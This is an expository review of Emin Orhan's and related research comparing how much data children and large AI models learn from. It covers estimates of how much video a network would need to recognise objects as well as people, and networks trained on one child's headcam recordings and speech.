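# Emin Orhan on human sample efficiency and the data gap with large models

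## How much data a child learns from, and how much a large model uses

Emin Orhan is a machine learning researcher who has studied what neural networks can learn from the sort of data people grow up with. At New York University, mostly between 2020 and 2024, Orhan trained networks on what the papers call human-like video, meaning long, continuous recordings filmed mostly from the wearer's viewpoint. Orhan's stated aim was to find out what modern algorithms can learn from such data "without strong inductive biases", which are assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data, such as an innate tendency to divide a scene into objects. Orhan has since moved to neuroscience. *The Neural Pile* (Orhan and Wang, 2025) released about 476 billion units of recorded brain-cell activity from primates and rodents, and models trained on them. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026),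 which Orhan co-authored, presents models of mouse brain activity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, now lists Orhan as a research scientist.

Orhan's video work concerns sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People seem to need very little. The difference in amount and kind between the data a person learns from and the data used to train a large model is called the data gap. Orhan (2024) writes in *HVM-1*, a paper on video models, that people acquire language from about 100 million tokens at most and vision from a few years of continuous video, while developers commonly train language models on trillions of tokens and vision models on millions of still images from the internet.

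The data gap is the difference in how much data a child and a large model learn from, which is easy to confuse with a difference in sample efficiency. Comparing sample efficiency means comparing how much data each needs to reach the same level of performance, and a model that has read trillions of tokens can do many things that no child can.

### Counting words

Developers measure text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a longer word, and in English prose it averages roughly three quarters of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two new models, on 33 trillion tokens. That is 330,000 times Orhan's figure of 100 million.

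Orhan takes the phrase "data gap" from the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, who worked out the human side in more detail. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) takes a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, which gives 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year, so a keen reader might have met 400 million words by age twenty. A child who hears little speech gets perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five. By comparison, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about 25 trillion words if all of it is treated as English prose, though some of it surely is not.

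| Learner | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | about 4 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | about 400,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot of speech and does not read | 200 million | about 120,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot of speech and reads steadily | 400 million | about 60,000 |

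Frank compared people with the models of the time, GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, trained on a trillion. The gap was four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for the most literate adults. V4-Pro used 33 times as much text as Chinchilla, which widens the gap by about one and a half orders of magnitude. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how much text developers can find and afford to use.

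The better evidence on sample efficiency comes from comparing children and models that have had little language data. Even a child who has heard little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank wrote in 2023 that language models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent autocomplete at best and could not learn a new task from instructions. Others have since studied training at this scale, including through the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes these amounts as closer to what a child hears up to age 13.

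### Why children might need less

Frank offers three compatible explanations. Evolution may have given infants a rudimentary understanding of objects, agents and events, or brains wired to develop one quickly. Children's language is also grounded in the senses. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at a cup or holding one, whereas a language model has to learn about the world mostly from text. Finally, children learn actively and socially, in conversations that they help to steer and that adults often simplify for them. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, which presents a framework for how children learn language, leans towards this last explanation and attributes children's success to how they learn from information rather than how much of it they receive.

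Frank adds that some of the gap may come from unequal tests, because researchers give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support. Frank does not expect fairer tests to remove the gap, because adults pass most of the evaluations designed for language models despite having encountered far less language.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. The models' grammar improved acceptably as the transcripts grew, but their knowledge of meanings and of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. This may be because much of the meaning of everyday speech depends on surroundings that a transcript doesn't capture, or because synthetic text states more facts per word. Results also varied substantially from one child's transcripts to another's. *Specialization,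 Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that, with the total held at 100,000 words, text drawn from more children made models better at predicting new speech from the whole group but had no clear effect on grammar.

A newer candidate explanation is that children become more efficient learners over time. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to repeated parent reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between 12 and 24 months. The fitted values ran from 10.6 to 13.3, which means the odds rise more than a thousandfold over that year. Frank then trained GPT-2,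 a small and old language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found no acceleration, with κ close to 1. Children's maturing memory, faster processing and use of known words to work out new ones could explain the difference. The evidence on children comes from a statistical fit, not an experiment, and parents' reports also reflect children's growing ability to talk, as well as their word learning.

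### Counting something other than words

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) disputes the claim that humans are more data efficient than large models, which Emin Orhan calls a "pet peeve". He asks whether a three-year-old has really learned from less data than Llama 65B, a language model from Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The answer depends on the unit used to measure the data.

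V4-Pro was trained on about 200,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, assuming the child hears a million words a month. The gap is smaller if vision is counted. At their lower resolution, Orhan's HVM-1 models split about 4.3 seconds of video into 2,048 small patches, which Orhan also calls tokens, or 480 a second. At that rate, a child awake sixteen hours a day takes in about 100 billion patches in ten years, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 330 times as many. The child has taken in more pixels than the model has tokens, about 53 trillion at five frames a second (224 by 224 pixels, the format of Orhan's 2021 experiments).

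None of these conversions can establish how a child's data compares with a model's, because a pixel and a word carry different amounts of information. Consecutive video frames are nearly the same, and Orhan could train a network to fill in a clip with 90 percent of its patches hidden. Some evidence also counts against the idea that sensory data makes up the difference. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that adding other kinds of input to neural networks has not greatly changed how fast their performance improves with data. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from the 2026 dispute over forecasts of data-efficient AI, argues that billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people intelligent.

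Repetition also complicates the count, because developers can train a network on the same data several times and people replay memories. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that replaying a memory takes the place of new data rather than adding to it, because a person who is replaying one is not attending to the senses.

Measured in labelled examples, the gap is about a hundredfold, far smaller than the gap in words. ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, has about 1.3 million labelled training pictures in 1,000 categories. The human subjects whose scores serve as the benchmark had 13 labelled pictures per category to refer to, about 1 percent of what a network trained on all of ImageNet gets. But this count leaves out a lifetime of hearing people name objects such as dogs and teapots, and nobody knows how many labelled examples that amounts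 to.

### Orhan's test

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) argues that the data gap alone is not enough to conclude that neural networks are less sample efficient than people. Critics of deep learning often draw that conclusion, and add that networks would improve if engineers gave them more human-like inductive biases. But a child and a network that have had different data may differ in what they can do because of the data or because of the way they learn. Orhan writes that "the only reliable way" to establish the critics' claim is to simulate as faithfully as possible everything a developing human senses, train current models on it, and see how far they get.

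Orhan concedes that nobody can do this at present. In *Self-Supervised Learning Through the Eyes of a Child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) had already called the general question "currently infeasible" and narrowed it to whether a network can learn visual categories from children's headcam video. The 2021 paper proposes a similarly narrow test, which would record what a person sees over several years, train a network on the recording, and compare the network with the person at recognising objects.

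If the network matched people, it would have done so without touch, movement or conversation, and its algorithm would be at least as sample efficient as a human being for that task. If it fell short, the result would not show whether the cause was the missing inputs or a missing bias.

One of the three techniques used in the experiments is self-supervised learning, which trains a model on unlabelled data. The training task is made from the data itself, such as filling in hidden patches of video or predicting the next word of a text. Self-supervised learning suits a comparison with infants because children probably get few labelled examples early in life.

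A network trained this way has not learned the names of object categories, so it cannot yet take an object recognition test. The researcher must first finetune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the test task. Orhan uses few examples so that the network's knowledge of what things look like comes mainly from the video. In 2021, Orhan used 13 per category to match the human subjects.

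A scaling experiment deals with the shortage of video. Orhan had 1,301 hours of it in 2021, about 54 days, and trained networks on all of it, a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth. The next step was to fit a straight line,

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(hours),

and extend it to the human score. Here b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in video. Suppose a network scores 40 percent and the target is 90. If b is 10, the network needs five more tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the video. If b is 8, it needs about 1.8 million times. A modest error in the slope thus becomes a very large one in the answer, which is worth remembering when the answer, as in 2021, is a million years or more.

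### Two responses to a measured gap

Suppose the experiment does find a large gap. Orhan describes two ways of responding to it and gives each side something to prove.

An empiricist, who thinks knowledge comes mainly from experience, will say that a video stream leaves out much of what a child experiences. People also move, touch and act on things, and the same generic algorithms might catch up if they had those inputs too. Orhan accepts that human input is richer, but the empiricist must still show, in numbers, that the extra inputs contain enough information to close the gap.

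A rationalist, who thinks much of the mind's structure comes from evolution, will doubt that adding more senses would change the estimate much, and will want better models and algorithms, perhaps with human-like inductive biases. The rationalist then has to show that these changes improve sample efficiency by the required amount. Orhan saw some reason for optimism about this because self-supervised algorithms had been improving quickly.

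Frank's explanations divide in roughly the same way, with prior knowledge on the rationalist side and grounding on the empiricist side. Accelerating word learning is harder to classify, since it could come from a maturing brain or from what the child has already learned.

Orhan's later work explored a possibility that neither side was defending. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tested how much generic networks could learn from one child's headcam video alone. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) then asked whether existing methods might reach human level from a human amount of visual experience if the network and image resolution grew along with the data, without added senses or biases.

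## How much video a network needs to recognise objects: the estimates of 2021 and 2023

In 2021 Orhan estimated that a network would need between 0.9 million and 1.4 billion years of human-like video to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023 Orhan lowered the estimate to 2.3 years. The 2021 experiment increased only the amount of video, while the 2023 experiment also increased the size of the networks and the images.

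### The 2021 estimate

The 1,301 hours of video came from five collections. Nearly half, 636 hours, is films from AVA, a research dataset. Another 498 hours are from SAYCam, a set of headcam recordings from three children aged roughly 6 to 32 months. Most of the rest shows people cooking (80 hours) or a graduate student going about the day (70 hours). Only about half of the footage was therefore filmed from the viewpoint of someone wearing a camera.

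Orhan trained fairly small networks on this video with two self-supervised algorithms. Temporal classification cuts the video into short segments of equal length and trains the network to identify which segment a frame came from. Frames a few seconds apart usually share a segment, so the network must detect what stays the same as the camera moves, often the objects in view. DINO gives two copies of a network the same frame, cropped and recoloured differently for each. It trains one copy to match the output of the other, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights.

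Orhan finetuned the networks on 13 labelled pictures per ImageNet category, then measured their top-5 accuracy, the share of new pictures for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. Orhan took 90 percent as a reasonable lower bound on human accuracy.

With all 1,301 hours of video, the networks scored about 43 percent, 47 points short of the target. With one algorithm, accuracy rose by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in video. Gaining 47 points at that rate would take almost seven tenfold increases, or about six million times the video, which gives the estimate of 0.9 million years. With the other algorithm, accuracy rose by about 4.6 points per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take about ten tenfold increases, or about nine billion times the video, which is 1.4 billion years. The difference of 2.4 points in the slope makes the second estimate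 about 1,500 times as large as the first. The measurements cover only three tenfold increases, so both estimates are mostly extrapolation.

The estimates depend on the height of the line as well as its slope. Doubling the number of labelled pictures raised the scores by about 12 points. If the slopes stay the same, that cuts the estimates to around 15,000 years and 5 million years, even though the networks have seen no more video. The estimates also fall if finetuning is replaced with a linear probe, which fits a simple classifier to the trained network's output and leaves the network itself unchanged. If people really score higher, at 95 percent, the original estimates grow about fivefold and twelvefold.

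Orhan acknowledged that the exact values depend on such assumptions, but found that even under the most optimistic ones, a network would need orders of magnitude more video than a human lifetime provides. The estimates for distorted images were larger still. Orhan's poster on the experiment, *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need*, answered "No" to the question of whether current algorithms could reach human level on human experience.

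### Larger networks and sharper images

The networks differ from the human visual system in size and image resolution, as well as in data. By what Orhan calls a conservative estimate, the human brain has about 100 trillion connections devoted to vision, whereas the largest network in the 2023 experiment had 633 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The retina has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells, while a standard 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels.

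The 2023 experiment varied the amount of video, the size of the network and the resolution of the images. Orhan added Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of headcam video from more than 900 people, which brought the total to 4,971 hours. He used networks of four sizes, from 22 million to 633 million parameters, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and also trained the largest with images of 448 by 448 and 476 by 476. He trained each of these six set-ups on all 4,971 hours and on three random samples at each of four smaller sizes, the smallest being half an hour, for a total of 78 models.

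The algorithm was also different. A masked autoencoder hid 80 percent of each image's patches and learned to fill in the missing pixels from the rest. The main part of the network processed only the visible patches, which made it possible to train large models on a university budget. The method also barely alters the images beyond random cropping, while many other self-supervised algorithms rely on heavier changes that make the training data less like what people see.

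Orhan fitted the scores with this formula:

accuracy = (αₙ log n + βₙ) × (α_d log d + β_d) × (α_r log r + β_r)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels in an image. The α and β values are constants fitted to the data.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the gain from extra video depends on network size and image resolution. Suppose ten times as much video raises the first term from 4 to 5. If the product of the other two terms is 7, accuracy rises from 28 to 35 percent. If a bigger network and sharper images raise that product to 12, the same extra video raises accuracy from 48 to 60 percent, a gain of 12 points instead of 7. If the formula added the terms instead, a bigger network and sharper images would raise the starting accuracy but would not change the gain from extra video.

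Orhan tested every model under two conditions. In the stringent condition, he finetuned the models only on the labelled pictures given to the human subjects. For ImageNet, these were the 13 pictures per category. For the OOD test, which measures accuracy on distorted and restyled pictures, they were 321 practice pictures. The permissive condition used 2 percent of ImageNet's training pictures, about 26 per category, and added the practice pictures for the OOD test. Orhan included this condition to account partly for the labels people had learned before the test.

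| Test | Video (years) | Parameters (billions) | Image width (pixels) | Stringent (%) | Permissive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model trained | 0.6 | 0.6 | 476 | 59.8 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet, everything doubled | 1.2 | 1.3 | 672 | 71.8 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, everything quadrupled | 2.3 | 2.5 | 952 | 83.5 | 93.6 |
| OOD, best model trained | 0.6 | 0.6 | 476 | 28.0 | 39.0 |
| OOD, everything times 5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1,064 | 34.7 | 52.7 |
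| OOD, everything times 25 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 2,380 | 45.0 | 70.6 |

Humans score 90 percent or more on ImageNet and 72.3 percent on the OOD test. Orhan concluded from these projections that generic algorithms could reach human-level object recognition with a human amount of visual experience and no substantive inductive biases.

### How well the projections hold up

The estimate of 2.3 years applies only to the permissive condition. In the stringent condition, with 13 labelled pictures per category, the same network would score 83.5 percent, 6.5 points below the human level. This does not seriously weaken the ImageNet claim, because the formula predicts 90 percent in the stringent condition with about 3.3 years of video, provided the network and the images grow in proportion.

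The OOD result depends much more on labels. The largest projection comes within two points of people in the permissive condition but falls 27 points short in the stringent one. Extrapolated further, the formula reaches the human score in the stringent condition only with more than 350 years of video, again with everything else scaled up to match. It is hard to know which condition is fairer, because 321 pictures may be too few to teach object names to a network that has not been trained on any. But in the permissive condition, much of the performance comes from the additional labels, which weakens the conclusion about learning from video alone.

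The years in these projections are also years of continuous video. A person awake for sixteen hours a day takes about three and a half years to see 2.3 years of video, and about 21 years to see 14.2. Orhan considers the larger amount broadly within human bounds, which is fair for an adult. Children seem to need less. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 94 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures. Each child saw one of two kinds of distortion. The youngest group, aged 4 to 6, recognised fewer objects than adults, partly because they did badly on a few categories such as clocks and knives. But distortion lowered their scores by nearly the same proportion as adults' scores. A five-year-old has seen at most about 3.3 years of video, less than a quarter of the projected 14.2. The comparison is loose, since the OOD test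 includes other kinds of distortion and its human score comes from adults.

Huber and colleagues also found a much smaller gap than the one in Orhan's 2021 paper. Only one network they tested was about as robust as 13- to 15-year-olds for the number of images it had seen, and it had processed 7.2 billion images in training. If every fixation of the eyes counts as a new image, children of that age have seen about 779 million, roughly a tenth as many. Huber and colleagues think this count probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because much of what a person sees stays the same from one moment to the next. The network had also learned from internet pictures rather than human-like video.

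The 2023 estimate extrapolates much less far than the one from 2021. It extends to four times as much video, based on measurements over a 10,000-fold range, while the 2021 estimate extended to millions or billions of times as much, based on a thousandfold range. The weak points of the 2023 estimate are network size and image resolution. The two higher resolutions differ by only 13 percent in their number of pixels, so the resolution trend rests on little more than two points. Orhan also tried those resolutions only with the largest network, so the results can't show whether size and resolution multiply each other's benefits, as the formula assumes.

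The formula also has no ceiling. In the permissive condition, the second doubling of everything adds 10.5 points on ImageNet, bringing projected accuracy to 93.6 percent. Because the formula is a product of rising terms, each doubling adds more than the last, so one more would take accuracy above 104 percent. Real scores have to flatten before they reach 100 percent, and 93.6 percent is in the range where one would expect that to begin. The fitted curve already runs slightly high, since its shape implies at least 72.6 percent for the best trained model, which scored 71.4 percent. Orhan got broadly consistent results from two other formulas, but both are more flexible versions of the same product and neither has to level off at 100 percent, so their agreement is little evidence about flattening.

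### Why the two estimates are compatible

Orhan writes that the 2023 result is "not inconsistent" with the 2021 one. The two can be compared directly because the smallest network of 2023 is about the same size as the one trained with DINO in 2021. If that smallest network and its 224 by 224 images stay fixed and only the amount of video grows, the 2023 fits imply that reaching human level would take between 1 million and 100 million years of video. The 2021 range was about 1 million to 1 billion years. The two experiments used different algorithms and different amounts of video, but they gave roughly similar estimates of how slowly a small network improves with more video.

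The 2021 paper suggested that the algorithms might be orders of magnitude less data efficient than people. According to the 2023 paper, the estimates were so large because video alone had to make up for a small network. If so, an algorithm's sample efficiency depends on size and resolution, and an experiment on one small network cannot settle how efficient the algorithm would be at the scale of a brain. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the papers, but it assumes that the multiplication in the formula still holds beyond 633 million parameters.

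### Later tests

Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) ran the later experiment closest to the 2021 one, as they too increased only the data. In *The BabyView dataset*, they collected 868 hours of headcam video from young children in 31 families and combined it with SAYCam. They trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on several fractions of the data. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that matching the human score on ImageNet would take more than 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous video.

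Long and colleagues note that their estimate falls between Orhan's two and that the three are hard to compare. Long's team used a different algorithm and only video from the viewpoint of the person wearing the camera. Most importantly, they left the trained network unchanged and fitted a classifier to its output, whereas Orhan finetuned the whole network. Their result supports the 2021 finding that adding video alone improves recognition very slowly, but they did not test the effect of also enlarging the network and the images.

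Some of their other results are discouraging for any approach that relies on more video. When they added the last 424 hours of children's recordings, accuracy with a linear probe stayed at 53.3 percent. This is weak evidence, because even at Orhan's better 2021 slope the extra hours would have added only about one point. A more telling result is that a network trained on ImageNet's own pictures, without their labels, scored 77.6 percent from far fewer images. That network had the advantage of training on the kind of picture used in the test, but the gap still suggests that the variety of the images matters a great deal, and a child's home offers limited variety no matter how long the camera runs.

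Making the video more like what the eye takes in has not helped much with ImageNet either. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used a model of human gaze to predict where the wearers in Ego4D were looking. They cropped each frame around that point and trained networks to produce similar outputs for crops a second or a few seconds apart. This improved recognition of individual objects from new angles and against new backgrounds, in one network from an average of 59 to 67 percent. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the network's best guess, rose only from 49.5 to 49.6 percent in that network and from 49.5 to 49.9 in another. With 1 percent of the labels, top-5 accuracy barely passed 40 percent, against about 90 for people. That is well below the 59.8 percent of Orhan's best model, but Schaumlöffel and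 colleagues used smaller networks and a linear probe, so this does not contradict the 2023 formula.

Changing the algorithm has made a bigger difference. In HVM-1, Orhan trained on the same 4,971 hours as short clips instead of still frames, and ImageNet accuracy at 448 by 448 pixels rose from 71.0 to 77.3 percent in the permissive condition. Some other training settings differed, but the gain is more than half of what the 2023 formula projects from doubling the video, the network and the pixels together. Orhan suggested that human-level performance might be easier to reach than the 2023 paper had estimated. HVM-1 had 633 million parameters, and none of these later experiments trained an object-recognition network near the projected 2.5 billion parameters and 20,000 hours of video.

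*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that scale is the best answer when video is limited. The researchers trained a network on the 868 hours of BabyView to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new frame's patches. The earlier frame shows what things look like, so the new patches mainly add information about how they have moved. The researchers could then find an object's outline without labelled examples by shifting a patch in the input and seeing which other parts of the predicted image moved with it. A similar procedure judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 percent accuracy. Training on 132 hours from a single child worked nearly as well on most tasks. Performance fell substantially when the researchers instead hid patches evenly across both frames, which is good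 evidence that the built-in separation of appearance from movement matters.

Aw and colleagues argue that scale is enough when data are abundant but that built-in structure is the right design when they are not. This goes against Orhan's conclusion that such structure is unnecessary, though the two results concern different abilities. Aw and colleagues' model does not learn the names of object categories, which Orhan's ImageNet test requires.

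## What networks learn from children's recordings

Orhan's 2021 and 2023 estimates pooled video from many people, but a child has to learn from their own experience. In other work, Orhan and several colleagues trained networks on recordings from individual children.

### The recordings

Most of this work uses the SAYCam recordings (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Three English-speaking families each put a head-mounted camera on their baby about twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random one, usually for 60 to 80 minutes. The children are known as S, A and Y. S lived near Adelaide and wore the camera from 6 to 30 months of age. A and Y lived in the United States and wore it from 8 to 31 months and from 7 to 24 months, respectively.

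Orhan used 194 hours from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. If a child is awake for half of each day, these recordings cover about 2 percent of each child's waking hours over the period. The families were also unusual in that all three mothers were psychologists and none of the children had a sibling during the recordings.

### Objects and places

In 2020, Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a separate small network on each child's video by temporal classification with 288-second segments. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's output, using frames from S's recordings labelled with 26 categories, such as cat, chair and computer.

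The networks did well and sometimes beat one trained on ImageNet. Those trained on A's or Y's video also worked on S's frames. S's own network had an advantage because it was tested on frames from the video it had trained on. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, which makes the test easy if some are used to fit the probe and others to test it. The networks still did reasonably well when the researchers kept only one frame in ten, and when they tested the probe on toys that were not used to fit it. However, the network used an area of the picture larger than the cat to recognise it, so it may have relied partly on the surroundings.

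In 2024, Orhan and Lake published a much broader comparison in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, using larger networks, three self-supervised algorithms and nine tests. Seven tests involved classifying pictures, including ImageNet, distorted pictures and photographs of places, and two involved outlining objects. The DINO algorithm gave the best results. The table shows its average scores relative to those of the same network trained without labels on all of ImageNet.

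| Training data | Average score (full ImageNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| 200 hours of adults' headcam video | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

An untrained network scores 18.6, so training on S's video closed about 63 percent of the gap between an untrained network and the ImageNet-trained one. Matching the result from a tenth of ImageNet, or 128,000 photographs, took about 3.5 million video frames. Adding the other two children's video to S's raised the score by only half a point.

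Without any labels, the network trained on S's video learned to place pictures of the same kind of thing near each other, including dogs, birds, vehicles, food and musical instruments. It was worse at separating an object from its background. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, which suggests that a network has to see objects against many backgrounds to learn to separate them. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete the lower half of a picture. These usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

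Some developmental psychologists have proposed that infants are born with the ability to segment objects, or with a tendency to group things by kind (a taxonomic bias). Orhan and Lake suggest that such strong biases may be unnecessary, because their networks did both tasks reasonably well with only very general biases, such as treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. The evidence is stronger for grouping by kind than for segmenting objects. They leave open whether more video would fix the networks' trouble with objects or whether the networks would need a stronger built-in bias.

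### Differences between the networks and a child

Some differences favour the networks. Orhan and Lake trained them with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in a network to reduce its errors. This method is biologically implausible in deep networks, and if brains have to learn under tighter constraints, children may need more innate help than the networks did. The algorithms also used data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each frame, and it is unclear whether people do anything similar.

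In *Beyond learnability*, a reply to the paper, Yuan (2024) notes that children get many views of the same object by moving around it and handling it, much as augmentation produces many versions of a picture. This is a fair defence of cropping, but not of random colour changes, which don't happen in a child's world. Those changes may not matter much, though, since augmentation improved accuracy only slightly in the 2020 experiments.

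Other differences put the networks at a disadvantage. They received a tiny share of a child's visual experience, without sound or touch, and the video was often blurred or dark. Yuan suggests that blur may also have some benefit, since infants' own poor eyesight might help them notice the overall shapes that different views share.

The networks learned passively from video. Active learners might do better, because they could, for example, pick up a cup to see its other side. But the child had already chosen where to look and what to hold, so the networks may have benefited from video that a learner had partly organised.

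### Actions, and a trend that HVM-1 exceeded

A network cannot learn much about pouring or throwing from still frames. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), Orhan, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a 633-million-parameter network on clips of about 4.3 seconds, with 90 percent of each clip hidden. They finetuned it on 10 or 50 labelled clips per action and tested it on Kinetics-700, a collection of YouTube clips, and Something-Something-V2, in which people perform set actions with many different objects, making it harder to guess the action from the objects in view.

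The network trained on S's video did about as well as one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics clips. A version trained only on still frames did much worse on Something-Something-V2, which is good evidence that the video network had learned about movement. The video network's strengths did not closely match a young child's. With 50 labelled clips per action, its top-5 accuracy was 56 percent on ten simple actions that a 30-month-old should understand, such as opening or throwing something, and 64 percent on the other actions. It reached 97 percent on clips of someone turning the camera to the left.

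Orhan and colleagues also trained networks on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of S's video. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video. Extending this trend, they estimated that a hundred times as much video, closer to what a child of four or five has seen, would raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on Something-Something-V2 and about 20 on Kinetics, given 50 labelled clips per action.

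Orhan partly checked the earlier trend with HVM-1, training its two models on 4,971 hours of pooled video, about 26 times as much as S's. Both models scored above the trend on both collections. This may be because the pooled video came from hundreds of wearers instead of one child, making it more diverse, so each extra hour could add more. However, in the earlier study, adding A's and Y's video to S's had not improved action recognition, perhaps because some of their clips were too dark.

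The other possibility is that HVM-1's training settings were better. A network can learn more from the same video if it trains for longer or samples each recording differently. If so, the original line was too low for every amount of video. One of the HVM-1 models also used images with four times as many pixels. Training on parts of the pooled collection with fixed settings would help separate these explanations, but Orhan left that for later because of the computing required.

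The size of the improvement is also unclear. The higher-resolution HVM-1 model scored 65 percent on the ten simple actions and 71 percent on the others, 7 to 9 points above the network trained on S alone. Under the earlier trend, 26 times as much video would add about 20 points, so the scaling plots may use a different measure of accuracy.

### Linking words to images

Children do not learn what things are called by finetuning on labelled clips. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, a *Science* study that Orhan co-authored, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the speech in S's recordings instead of labels. They paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with the video frames around them, drawing on 61 hours recorded when S was between 6 and 25 months old, about 1 percent of S's waking hours in that period.

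Their method is contrastive, which means that it trains on both matching and mismatched pairs. A vision network, already trained on S's video alone, turns frame i into a list of numbers, vᵢ. A language network has a list of numbers for each word and averages them to represent the whole utterance, uᵢ. The product vᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar frame i is to utterance j. For each frame in a batch, the program then calculates the probability of picking the utterance that really went with it:

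p(i) = exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ)

Training adjusts the word lists and the last layer of the vision network to raise this probability, and does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. If τ is 0.07 and a frame has a similarity of 0.3 to its own utterance and 0.1 to each of three others, the probability of a correct match is about 85 percent. Most utterances containing "ball" also contain other words, and the rooms vary, but balls appear more often with "ball" than with other words, so over many batches the numbers for the word move towards those for the object.

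In the test, the network had to choose which of four images matched a word, so guessing would score 25 percent. One set of images came from S's recordings and covered 22 categories. The other consisted of new photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 64 categories.

| Network | S's recordings (%) | New photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on S's video and speech | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
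| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames from S | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled version scored close to chance, so the learning depended on hearing words while the right things were in view. On S's own frames the network came within about five points of CLIP, but this overstates its ability, since many of those frames are ambiguous and CLIP had never trained on S's home. On the clean photographs it was 65 points behind. It also learned accidental associations. For example, it confused hands with sand because S's family mostly said "hand" while S was playing with sand.

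### Whether children learn this way

The study is evidence that a generic network can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. That weakens the argument that children must have special machinery for learning words because the task would otherwise be impossible. Jessica Sullivan, who helped create SAYCam, said in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that she had believed that argument until the study changed her mind.

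The study does not show that children learn words this way. The psychologist Linda Smith called it an elegant demonstration but insufficient evidence of what happens in a child. Vong and colleagues note that their network learned from still frames and written transcripts and went through the same data many times, while children hear continuous speech and experience each moment only once. They also do not rule out that children use social cues or built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings. Brenden Lake, the senior author, said that the words the network learned easily are not the ones children learn fastest.

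Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, pointed out that the study covered only nouns for physical objects, while children also learn verbs, sentence structure and abstract concepts. The BabyLM Challenge tests some of this with text alone. Models trained on at most 100 million words can learn a good deal of grammar, but they have more trouble with meaning and knowledge of the world, as the *Baby Scale* results on children's transcripts also suggest. Adding pictures has not easily solved this. In the challenge's 2024 round, no entry in the text-and-image track beat the organisers' baseline models.

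### Tests on more children

In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) used automatic transcription to repeat the word-learning experiment with all three SAYCam children. In a test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51 percent for S, 49 for Y and 43 for A. A network trained on one set of S's videos scored 57 percent on frames from another set, so the original result did not depend on testing with familiar videos. But on new photographs, the networks for A and Y scored only about 30 and 28 percent. A's parents often talked to each other about things that were out of view, which may explain the lower scores.

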